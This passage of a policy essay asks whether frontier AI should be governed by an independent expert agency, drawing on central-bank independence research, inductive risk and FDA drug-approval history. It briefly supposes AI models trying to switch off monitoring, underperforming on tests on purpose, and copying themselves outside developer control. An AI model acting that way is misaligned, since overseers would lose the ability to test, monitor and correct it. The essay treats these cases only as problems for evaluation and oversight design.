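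*The expertocratic shortcut*, a response to Lafont's book, adds that politicians too can defer blindly, by letting scientists set the agenda. This could happen with AI even if ministers kept every formal power. Evaluators test for the dangers they know how to measure, such as hacking ability, and a minister who reads only their reports may never consider the dangers they left out.

Giving the decision to ordinary people doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) proposes that citizens' assemblies of ordinary people help control AI, and help decide whether anyone should use it at all in fields such as child protection. Lafont opposes giving binding power to assemblies chosen by lot because their members answer to nobody and often change their minds after hearing evidence that the rest of the public never sees. Someone outside the assembly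 therefore has no more reason to expect to agree with its majority than with its minority.

### Sending the power back to the legislature

Leah Downey, a political economist at King's College London, wants the legislature to keep using its power over central banks. It would revisit monetary policy repeatedly, perhaps by renewing the central bank's charter at intervals. The publisher's summary of Downey (2024), *Our Money*, describes a principled case against independent central banks, which she thinks have fed popular hostility to both experts and elected politicians.

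Her view does not support a president who tries to take over an agency. In the Rhodes Center's podcast *Independent from who exactly?* (2025), she rejected both President Trump's pressure on the Federal Reserve and the Fed's independence in its current form. She said that anyone who wants to change the Fed should ask Congress to rewrite its law. She considers it a strange idea of democracy to let one elected person control the printing of money. English history supports her point. The legal historian Christine Desan writes that modern central banking began in England as a way of moving power over money from the king to Parliament.

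Hughes argues in *Banking on Democracy* that Downey is wrong to describe Congress as passive. Since 1980, Congress has changed how the Fed supervises banks, required it to run stress tests, and allowed it to lend to medium-sized businesses. Hughes thinks legislators should set goals and hold the Fed to them rather than manage its policy, and he asks whether Downey would also have them choose which antitrust cases the FTC brings. Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, argues that healthy democracies deliberately keep some matters away from the legislature. The Bill of Rights protects free speech partly because voters might have given it up in a moment of anger.

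The harm done by returning power to the legislature depends on how often it happens. In the approval game, the rule against unsafe models must last longer than it takes to develop a model if it is to influence developers, but it need not be permanent. If an AI agency's mandate came up for renewal every five years, most developers could plan around it, though a company might hold back a risky model in the final year in the hope of a more lenient law.

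### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

The best reply to all three critics comes from Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and a 2012 essay, *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, he proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose their society's aims and how to trade them off against one another, while politicians, civil servants and scientists work out how to achieve them. Citizens can have a view on how much unemployment they would accept to keep prices stable without knowing how interest rates affect employment.

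Christiano knew that experts could use their superior knowledge to pursue their own aims, but he thought other people could catch them because knowledge overlaps. A civil servant trained in economics can follow much of what an academic economist says, and a minister can follow much of what the civil servant says. Rival parties and interest groups have their own experts, who gain by exposing a bad argument. Citizens can also judge some results directly, though with AI it would be too late to learn from the worst result.

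Lafont comes close to accepting this division. In *A militant defence of democracy* (Lafont 2020), she allows unelected experts to set interest rates, provided citizens have already settled the goals and priorities. She gives pandemic policy as an example of a choice that experts can inform but not make. Doctors and economists can explain what a lockdown would cost and how many lives it would save, but citizens must decide which risks are worth taking.

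In practice, legislatures often state the aims so vaguely that experts end up making the trade-offs. Unver (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, argues that this is happening under the EU's AI Act. The Act sets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, and relies on private standards bodies to turn them into technical rules. A company that follows those standards is presumed to have obeyed the law. Experts and industry representatives therefore make most of the decisions about acceptable risk, with few ordinary citizens present. Unver's examples concern high-risk uses such as hiring software rather than frontier models, but legislatures have the same habit of setting vague aims for both.

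### Inductive risk and the release threshold

Even if legislators wrote clearer laws, a deeper difficulty would remain. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid moral choices when they decide whether a claim is true. No amount of evidence makes a scientific claim certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is good enough. How good it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

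A simple calculation shows what this means for AI. Suppose that a model will bring a benefit $B$ if nothing goes wrong and cause a loss $L$ if it leads to a catastrophe, which has probability $p$. Blocking the model brings neither. An agency that judges by expected value should release it when

$$(1-p)B - pL > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose $B$ is $50 billion and two experts have studied the model and agree that $p$ is 0.1%. They can still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about $L$, the loss from a catastrophe. One puts it at $5 trillion, calculates a limit of 50/5,050, or about 1%, and releases the model. The other puts it at $500 trillion, calculates a limit of about 0.01%, and halts the model. With these figures, the decision changes when $L$ passes about $50 trillion, which is less than half of the world's annual output.

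Much of the gap between $5 trillion and $500 trillion could come from value judgements. If the agency counts each death as a loss of $10 million, somewhat below the figure American agencies have recently used, $5 trillion represents 500,000 deaths and $500 trillion represents 50 million. How many people would die is partly a factual question, but whose deaths to count is a value judgement. If a catastrophe would kill 50 million people spread evenly around the world, an agency that counted only American deaths would count about two million, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

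| What the agency counts | $L$ | Highest acceptable $p$ | Decision if $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 deaths | $5 trillion | About 1% | Release |
| 50 million deaths worldwide | $500 trillion | About 0.01% | Halt |
| The same catastrophe, American deaths only | $20 trillion | About 0.25% | Release |

*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concludes that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because people in other countries would suffer from their use but have no vote on it. Future generations can't vote either, and an agency that counted them might put $L$ far above $500 trillion. Using expected value at all is another choice, because some people would refuse a small chance of disaster even when the average outcome is good. Dahl's two nuclear strategies leave the same choice open.

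Legislators could make many of these choices in advance. They could fix the value of a life and say whether to count foreigners and future people. They couldn't set a single $L$ for all models, because a model that might help someone shut down a power grid threatens fewer people than one that might help someone start a pandemic. But they could set a maximum probability for each size of disaster, for example one in 10,000 for anything that might kill a million people. The FRONTIER Act does not go this far. It requires expected benefits to outweigh the risk, which is the formula above without a value for $L$.

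Politicians might not want to vote on the number, since they wouldn't enjoy defending that vote at the next election. But if they refuse, the decision still depends on a number, and an official or evaluator chooses it, perhaps without noticing.

In 1956, Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, proposed that scientists report only the probability $p$ and let others decide what to do. Freedman's plan to insulate the facts relies on much the same idea. Rudner had anticipated this proposal and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that the probability has that value.

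Heather Douglas gave a more concrete example of the problem in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In studies of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, different pathologists examined the same liver slides and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who can't tell whether a growth is malignant has to lean one way or the other. Calling it malignant makes needless regulation more likely, and calling it benign makes it more likely that people will get cancer.

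AI testers face borderline cases too. Suppose they run a model 1,000 times and find one transcript in which it may have tried to switch off its monitoring, or may just have misread an instruction. The failure rate is 0.1% if they count it as a failure and zero if they don't. A legislature could order testers to count every doubtful case as a failure, but someone must still decide which cases are doubtful.

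How much this weakens Christiano's reply depends on how much such choices can change $p$. If honest testers' estimates of $p$ differ by a factor of two, a legislated limit would decide most cases, and citizens would keep control of the important choice. If the estimates differ by a factor of 100, the choice of tester could matter as much as the choice between $5 trillion and $500 trillion. For the most speculative dangers, a factor of 100 seems more realistic. Published guesses about the chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction range from far below 1% to more than 50%, though they concern AI as a whole and not the release of one model.

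### Doubts about more democracy

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thinks many calls for public control of AI misunderstand what democracy requires. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) opposes having more people take part in more decisions about how companies design and use the technology. Himmelreich argues that democratic approval matters most when someone claims the authority to coerce, which much AI development does not involve. Legislatures, courts and regulators already provide ways to govern it. Participation also takes time and money, so it tends to favour people who have plenty of both, and a majority can overlook injustices that a careful official would notice.

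Himmelreich's first point does little to protect an independent agency from criticism, because a halt order is plainly coercive. Its defenders can make more use of his conclusion that governments should improve the democratic quality of the officials who carry out policy instead of adding more meetings. That approach fits an agency that has clear aims and explains its decisions publicly. LSE's *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* adds that ignoring experts can threaten equal freedom, for example when an ill-informed decision violates a minority's rights.

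Liberals who fear expert power criticize expert agencies from the opposite direction. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* responds to Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel's proposal for a global AI agency, which would also have worked on ways to combat misinformation. The essay warns that governments could use such an agency's expert verdicts as cover for censorship. It argues that experts often win power by predicting doom, and advises readers to "value expertise, but fear expert power".

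The censorship worry is much weaker for an agency that tests models for hacking or weapons and has no say over speech. The point about doom applies better to the release formula, because an agency grows more important as $L$ rises. Its staff therefore have a reason to believe a higher estimate of $L$, just as a developer's staff have a reason to believe a lower one. This supports Christiano's demand that citizens set the trade-off, and it gives people who distrust both the agency and the companies a reason to want the number in a statute.

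### Whom the public wants in charge

Surveys show broad support for rules but less agreement about who should make them. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) reports a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults. In it, 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if that meant fewer rules. Asked who should create the rules, with more than one answer allowed, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together on shared rules, and 16% chose letting each company write its own. Asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, many more than chose the government or the companies.

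The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain in late 2024 for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025). Of those surveyed, 88% thought it important for "the government or regulators" to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question grouped ministers and regulators together, so the result doesn't show which of them people would rather trust with that power.

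Trust in government also varies widely between countries. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered the United States and more than 28,000 adults in 24 other countries. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their government to do so and 47% distrusting it.

All three surveys predate the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which may have changed what Americans think of government control. Americans' preference for independent testers fits Freedman's plan well, but it is weak evidence of support for an independent agency, since people can want outsiders to run the tests and still want an elected president to act on the results. None of the surveys included a question about how many deaths, at what probability, a new model's benefits could justify.

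## Does the case for central bank independence carry over to AI?

Even Lafont would let unelected experts set interest rates. Economists have studied central banks more closely than any other kind of independent agency, so they offer the best chance of learning what insulating an agency from politics achieves. The findings matter for AI only if central banks succeed for reasons that would also hold for an agency that judged AI models.

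### What independence did for inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The more independent a country's central bank was, the lower and steadier its inflation tended to be. From 1955 to 1988, prices rose by about 3% a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and by about 8% a year in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones (charted in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*). Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or inflation-adjusted interest rates, so independence seemed to lower inflation without visible harm to the rest of the economy.

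The pattern is weaker outside the rich world. When Cukierman and colleagues compared 72 countries between 1950 and 1989, legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the industrial countries. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had some of the highest inflation anywhere, even though their laws made their central banks more independent than most. Japan and Morocco had low inflation and some of the least independent banks. In developing countries, inflation and the turnover of central bank governors seemed to affect each other. High turnover in one decade was followed by higher inflation in the next, and high inflation was followed by higher turnover, probably because people blamed the bank for rising prices and it lost authority.

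Cukierman and his colleagues also checked which parts of the law mattered in industrial countries. Limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result. The rules on the governor's tenure, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant. The finding rests on only 79 observations, one per country per decade, but it counts against the view that independence depends mainly on long terms and for-cause removal. It suggests that a fixed limit in a statute may restrain politicians better than a well-protected commissioner does.

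Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that these comparisons wrongly attribute low inflation to central bank independence. Banks and other financial firms lose money when inflation is high or erratic, so they lobby for stable prices. He thought that a strong, united financial lobby leads to both an independent central bank and low inflation. To test this, he scored how effectively each country's financial sector could oppose inflation. A country scored higher if its banks could also deal in securities or insurance, if a body other than the central bank supervised them, if it was a federation, and if its legislature had few parties. Across seventeen OECD countries from the 1950s to the 1980s, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. Once he included the score, the central bank's legal independence no longer helped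 predict inflation.

Posen's score is crude. Federations differ from other countries in many ways besides their bankers' influence, and with seventeen countries it is hard to separate the effect of a lobby from the effect of the independence it supposedly produces. Posen also thought a central bank needs both legal protection and powerful supporters.

An AI agency might lack the political support that central banks have. Bankers are the best-organised lobby around a central bank, and they want the stable prices it is supposed to deliver, whereas the best-organised lobby around an AI agency would be the companies it might stop. Some businesses would gain from strict limits, including insurers and the banks that hackers might attack. Several companies called officials about Fable 5 in June 2026, although outsiders can't tell whether they feared hackers or a competitor. Businesses would have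 to support an AI agency for many years to match the support bankers have given central banks.

### Looking for a cause

Comparing countries can't easily show what central bank independence causes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* explains. Voters who already hate inflation may choose both an independent bank and low inflation. Many early studies also include years of fixed exchange rates, when countries that tied their currencies to the dollar had roughly the same inflation as the United States, regardless of their central bank laws.

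More recent researchers have tracked countries before and after they changed the law. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, covered 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, with 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. They also tried to isolate reforms that inflation had not prompted. Moving from the least to the most independent quarter of central banks eventually lowered annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 points in developing ones. The large effect in developing countries contradicts Cukierman's result, perhaps because reforms work slowly and earlier studies measured their effects too soon. Romelli (2025) found that larger reforms take ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline, and that reforms do more in countries that have not reversed earlier ones. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque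 (2025) found the strongest effects in democracies.

These studies are better than the early ones, but they haven't settled the matter. Athanasopoulos and Jung work for central banks, and Athanasopoulos and his colleagues concede that findings in the wider literature conflict. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies in which the general quality of a country's institutions predicted inflation and central bank independence did not. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) shows a similar link between effective government and low inflation across a wider set of countries. *Independent Central Banks* reports that governments chose governors for more political reasons after passing laws to insulate them, and that inflation was worse where appointments became more political. A president who can't dismiss an official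 has more reason to appoint a loyal one, and the same would be true of an AI commissioner.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) studies pressure itself instead of laws. Drechsel counted more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials in the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had six. A president may call the Fed for advice in a recession, so the count alone doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel therefore built his estimate around late 1971, when Nixon wanted a strong economy before the 1972 election. Nixon was in contact with the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of two successive quarters, and Burns reportedly gave in.

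Drechsel put these counts into a statistical model along with interest rates, prices, output and government spending. He assumed that pressure explained most of the contacts in those two quarters, and that it lowered interest rates and raised prices for the first six months. He estimated the rest from the data. Ten extra contacts in a quarter cut the interest rate by about one percentage point and left prices about 4% higher after several years. Half of Nixon's pressure for six months would be 17 contacts, so prices would be about 1.7 × 4%, or 7%, higher after a decade, which is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Output and unemployment didn't improve.

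The range of plausible effects is wide, and Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold and froze wages and prices in August 1971. Drechsel checked for the influence of such events by estimating a general inflation shock for 1971, which faded quickly, and by adding evidence on Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s, which gave similar results. I think the direction of the effect is more believable than the 7% figure. Burns had a Fed governor's legal protection throughout, so Drechsel's estimate shows what pressure can do to a legally independent bank.

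### The inflation of 2021–2023 and the attacks on the Fed

Central bank independence did not prevent the inflation that followed the pandemic. Annual inflation reached 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and 10.6% in the euro area that October, and both the Fed and the European Central Bank had kept interest rates near or below zero into 2022. The study that Marginal Revolution quotes linked the 2022 surge mainly to a country's imports from Russia, probably of gas, and to how those imports combined with its growth after the pandemic.

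The IMF's *Strengthen Central Bank Independence to Protect the World Economy* (2024) argues that central banks then brought inflation down to manageable levels by raising interest rates, while reducing the risk of a hard landing. It also cites research finding that, from 2007 to 2021, people's expectations of inflation were steadier where central banks were more independent. In Turkey, by contrast, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and demanded lower interest rates, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

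The United States has since become a test case too. President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook and put his economic adviser Stephen Miran on the Fed's board, where Miran voted for lower rates every time, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Heads to First Rate Decision Under a Cloud*. In January 2026 news broke that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of the chair, Jerome Powell, over a building renovation and his testimony to Congress about it. The department dropped the case in April, and Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, took over in May, as City Journal's *The Real Threat to Fed Independence* recounts. Yet the Fed raised interest rates in September. Trump called the board "hostile" but defended Warsh, according to Carter (2026), *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh*.

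The harm done by these attacks is harder to measure. Inflation was already a problem, at 2.8% in November 2025 after five years above the Fed's 2% target, according to Fair Observer's *Should Powell Stay on the Warsh Board?*. City Journal thought in May 2026 that bond investors expected higher inflation and a less independent Fed. By September bond yields were rising so fast that the Fed risked losing investors' confidence, according to Rapley's *Trump cannot bend the Fed to his will* (2026). But yields also rise when governments borrow more, and it is too early to separate the causes. Drechsel found that pressure affects people's expectations only after a long delay. The September decision is good evidence that a committee with twelve votes can defy the president who chose its chair, although rising yields may have left it little choice.

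### Tucker's conditions for insulation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in his book *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give a decision to officials whom elected politicians can't easily control. He would allow it only under certain conditions:

- The legislature can state the goal, and outsiders can monitor whether the agency is meeting it.
- The public's preferences are reasonably settled and concern a serious cost to society.
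- Politicians would have real trouble keeping a promise to pursue the goal.
- The agency's instruments work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge how it uses them.
- The agency would not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values.

Tucker also explains why an unelected official might keep a promise that a politician would break. Officials who care about the respect of their peers and the public can earn it by achieving the goal the legislature gave them. This works only if people can monitor whether they achieved it. Price stability meets Tucker's conditions better than most goals would, which is unsurprising given that he spent more than thirty years at a central bank.

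### A goal that somebody can check

Statisticians publish price figures every month. If a central bank aims for 2% inflation and gets 6%, anyone can see the miss within a year, and legislators can demand an explanation. The bank may have a good excuse, such as a jump in gas prices, but it has to give one.

Congress could give an AI agency an equally precise goal, such as keeping the chance that any released model causes a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000, but it would be hard to tell whether the agency met it. Suppose it blocks ten models, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each decision is right, because the risk is ten times the limit. But the chance that all ten models would have been harmless is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the agency has most likely prevented nothing. The developers can calculate exactly how much money they lost, but nobody will ever know whether the agency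 prevented a catastrophe.

Excessive leniency would stay hidden too, just as a careless private regulator would probably still have a clean record after five years.

Many central banks face this problem themselves, because they supervise commercial banks to prevent financial crises, and a crisis that doesn't happen leaves no trace either. Tucker proposes that the legislature set a standard of resilience that outsiders can check in ordinary years. For example, a rule that banks must hold capital worth a fixed share of their assets is much easier to check than an instruction to be prudent.

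Congress could do the same for AI by replacing "prevent catastrophe" with something observable, such as a limit on how many of a standard set of hacking tasks a released model may complete. An agency could also publish forecasts of smaller events, such as how many new models outsiders will jailbreak within three months, so that anyone could check them against the results. An agency that was badly wrong about jailbreaks would deserve little trust about pandemics, but a good record would be weaker evidence of its reliability, since a rare disaster may come from a weakness that does not show up in small failures.

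### Settled preferences and hard promises

Preventing mass deaths is an uncontroversial aim, and in Gallup's survey most Americans wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. But that agreement doesn't settle how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. American policy has already reversed once. In 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025.

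Preferences about inflation took time to settle as well. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, after two decades of inflation problems, and elected ministers set interest rates to meet it until the government gave that job to the Bank of England in 1997. An AI law could follow the same order. Ministers would apply a published limit for some years, and Parliament or Congress would consider delegating the job once voters had seen what they had to give up under the limit.

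Advocates of insulation have a stronger argument about promises, since a president competing with China may feel the same temptation as the government in the approval game. But monetary policy differs in an important way, because a government gains nothing from extra inflation once people expect it. Drechsel's finding that pressure raised prices without raising output fits this theory. A public that limits its government's control over interest rates therefore gives up very little.

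Relaxing an AI limit may bring lasting benefits, such as better medicine, and a later government that thinks the limit too strict may be right. Insulating the decision from politics could then keep an outdated judgment in place when a better one is available. The comparison with monetary policy works best for dangers that would arrive after the next election.

Tucker has another argument for independence that doesn't depend on temptation. English parliaments fought kings for the right to approve taxes, and a government that controls the creation of money can get around that right by letting inflation shrink its debts. He concludes that the elected executive is the last body that should hold this power. A similar argument might apply to AI, because a president who decides which companies may release their models could use that power to get things Congress never voted for. A president might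 want, for example, the kind of military uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon have disputed. But this argument only supports taking the decision away from the President, and Congress could do that by giving it to a court instead of an independent agency.

### Instruments, winners and losers

Economists know that higher interest rates eventually lower inflation, even if they disagree about how much and how soon. An AI agency could be fairly sure that a halt order would keep an American company from selling a model, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded or stop a laboratory in another country. It would also depend on tests to decide when to issue the order, and those tests are much less reliable than a price index.

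Central banks also have many outside critics. Academic economists check their forecasts, and bond traders lose money if they misjudge the banks. But a large share of the people best able to check an AI agency's decisions work for the companies it would regulate. Independent evaluators and universities could reduce the reliance on company experts, but only if the law gave them access to the models.

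When interest rates rise, savers gain and people with variable-rate mortgages lose. Posen noted that bringing inflation down has raised unemployment at least as much in countries with independent central banks as elsewhere. Tucker accepts side effects like these but wants the legislature to decide on any large redistribution. Critics have challenged the European Central Bank's bond purchases in court, arguing that they went too far.

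An AI agency would have much more trouble than a central bank avoiding choices about values and about who gains or loses. A halt order applies to one company, may cost it billions, and sends its customers to rivals. A limit on every developer is more like an interest rate, which a central bank sets without choosing who borrows. But if the agency also had to decide whose deaths to count, or which foreigners may use a model, it would be choosing values on the public's behalf.

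### Which AI jobs an independent agency could do

Frontier AI is too broad to pass or fail Tucker's conditions as a whole, so it makes more sense to apply them to particular jobs. The grades below are rough judgements.

| Job | Goal that outsiders can check | Settled preferences | Promise that is hard to keep | Instruments that work | No big choice of winners or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
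| Applying a test limit fixed by statute | Yes | Yes, once legislators have voted | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Updating the tests | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ordering an emergency halt | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Choosing the limit | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Setting the pace of AI development | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Applying a fixed limit is the task most like that of a central bank with an inflation target. Suppose Congress decided that no company may release a model that completes more than a fifth of a secret set of hacking exercises with its safeguards switched on. The agency would run the exercises and publish the score. Other testers could repeat the measurement, as technicians did with the chimneys in Gujarat, and a president who wanted an exception for a favoured company would have to ask Congress for it. Cukierman's finding about lending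 limits gives this design some support, because there too the useful part of the law was a limit that politicians could not quietly change.

The limit would go out of date, however. Companies might train their models on similar exercises, and a capable model might underperform on purpose. Someone would have to replace the exercises regularly, and whoever did so could make the limit stricter or looser without changing the law. Statisticians have a similar power when they revise the basket of goods in a price index. Most countries leave that job to a statistical office so that the central bank doesn't choose the measure of its own success. An AI law could likewise have one body write the exercises and another apply the limit. Erika McEntarfer's dismissal suggests that the people who write the exercises would need protection too.

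Emergency halts are harder to delegate because officials must act quickly on incomplete evidence, often against one company. Tucker wants central banks to publish their plans for emergencies in advance and stay within their legal powers during them. An AI agency could publish a list of events that would trigger a halt, such as proof that a model had copied itself outside its developer's control. A danger missing from the list would still require judgement, and elected officials have a stronger claim than the agency to make that judgement.

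Choosing the limit and setting the pace of development both fail most of the conditions for delegation. There is no agreed measure of how fast AI should advance, and surveys don't show what speed the public wants. Slowing down would delay treatments for people who are ill now to protect people later, and it would help whichever foreign laboratories the agency couldn't regulate. Only the condition about promises clearly favours delegation, because a government that promised to go slowly would face great pressure to speed up once a rival pulled ahead. Governments have usually handled promises like that by treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles, because a treaty also binds the rival.

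## Can an agency know enough and act in time? The record of drug approval

Even an agency that only applied a fixed limit would need results from good tests before anyone used the model. The FDA has the same problem with every new drug, because the company that developed the drug knows far more about it than any official does. Approval regulation makes the company supply the evidence before it can sell the drug, so a company that hides its results or never runs the tests earns nothing from the drug.

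### How a drug gets approved

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before it gives the drug to people, it must send the FDA those results and a plan for the trials, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trials. Phase 1 trials are mainly used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated average times and success rates for 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021).

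| Stage | Typical number of people | Average time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Application and FDA review | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the shares gives a drug entering phase 1 about an 8% chance of reaching the market, and the whole process takes about ten and a half years. Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo (2019), in *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters*, traced drugs through the phases differently and put the chance at about 14%.

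Companies know what evidence the FDA will want, so they drop most weak drugs themselves. The FDA can therefore reject few of the applications it receives without being lenient. Similarly, the regulator in the approval game never had to block a model once developers believed that it would.

The FDA also influences the evidence long before judging it. After phase 2, its staff usually meet the company to discuss the design of phase 3, including the endpoint, the result that will count as success, such as survival after five years. A company can ask for a written agreement on the design. When the application arrives, FDA reviewers often reanalyse individual patients' records instead of relying on the company's summary. They also see every company's failed trials, which competitors rarely do. Much of the FDA's expertise comes from this access, and a government couldn't gain that expertise just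 by hiring good scientists.

### Thalidomide and the cost of the 1962 law

The FDA used to have less control over new drugs. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed it, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. She still hadn't approved the drug in November 1961, when German doctors linked it to severe birth defects.

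Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, counts 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken the drug abroad, but others had taken samples that Richardson-Merrell gave to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "investigational" drug. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market, but the law gave her little control over what a company did before approval.

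In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug needed the FDA's positive approval, however long that took, and companies had to show that it was effective as well as safe. The FDA also gained power over trials in people.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the new law did more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model of the earlier period, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors, and it predicted that the number would have stayed at about 40 without the law. He also looked for the law's benefits. If doctors had been prescribing useless new drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the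 law hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs would have.

But the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978), compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If companies in both countries faced the same difficulties apart from the American law, the law would explain a halving of research productivity. That is a large effect, but smaller than Peltzman's comparison suggests.

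Peltzman also trusted doctors too much. After 1962 the FDA had outside scientists review the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had evaluated 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Many had sold for decades without doctors noticing that they didn't work.

Nobody knows how many disasters like thalidomide the law prevented, or how many patients died for lack of drugs that companies never developed.

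### Deadlines

In October 1988 AIDS activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland because they believed its caution was killing them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, in return for a promise to meet deadlines. The fees raised fears that industry would capture the agency, but they also paid for about 600 more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved over the following decade. The FDA now aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for drugs that promise a major improvement. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline.

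In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe, was about 56,000 years of life lost. On their figures, the extra reviewers were well worth the money.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn showed that FDA drug approvals piled up in the weeks just before review deadlines. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. This estimate is very uncertain because companies withdraw few drugs, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA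 staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal. But Carpenter and three other colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

The American AI Security Act, which House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, takes a riskier approach to AI. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could generally release a model only after following the agency's recommendations, or if the government missed the deadline. The 1938 drug law also allowed release when the government missed its deadline. Kelsey could restart her clock by asking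 for more data, and an AI reviewer would need a similar power if a developer answered questions slowly.

### A reputation instead of tenure

Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power to refuse some of the world's richest companies comes from its reputation among doctors, patients, scientists, legislators and the companies themselves. The thalidomide case made Kelsey a national hero, and politicians who attacked her agency afterwards risked looking careless with children's lives. The agency's power can't come from job security, because the President has always been able to dismiss its commissioner.

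The FDA's reputation protected it in 2020. President Trump wanted a Covid vaccine before the November election, but the FDA planned to require about two months of safety data after the last dose, which made a vaccine by then impossible. The White House delayed this requirement, then gave way in October. By then the vaccine makers had publicly promised not to apply until large trials showed their vaccines were safe and effective. They needed the FDA's approval to persuade people to take their products.

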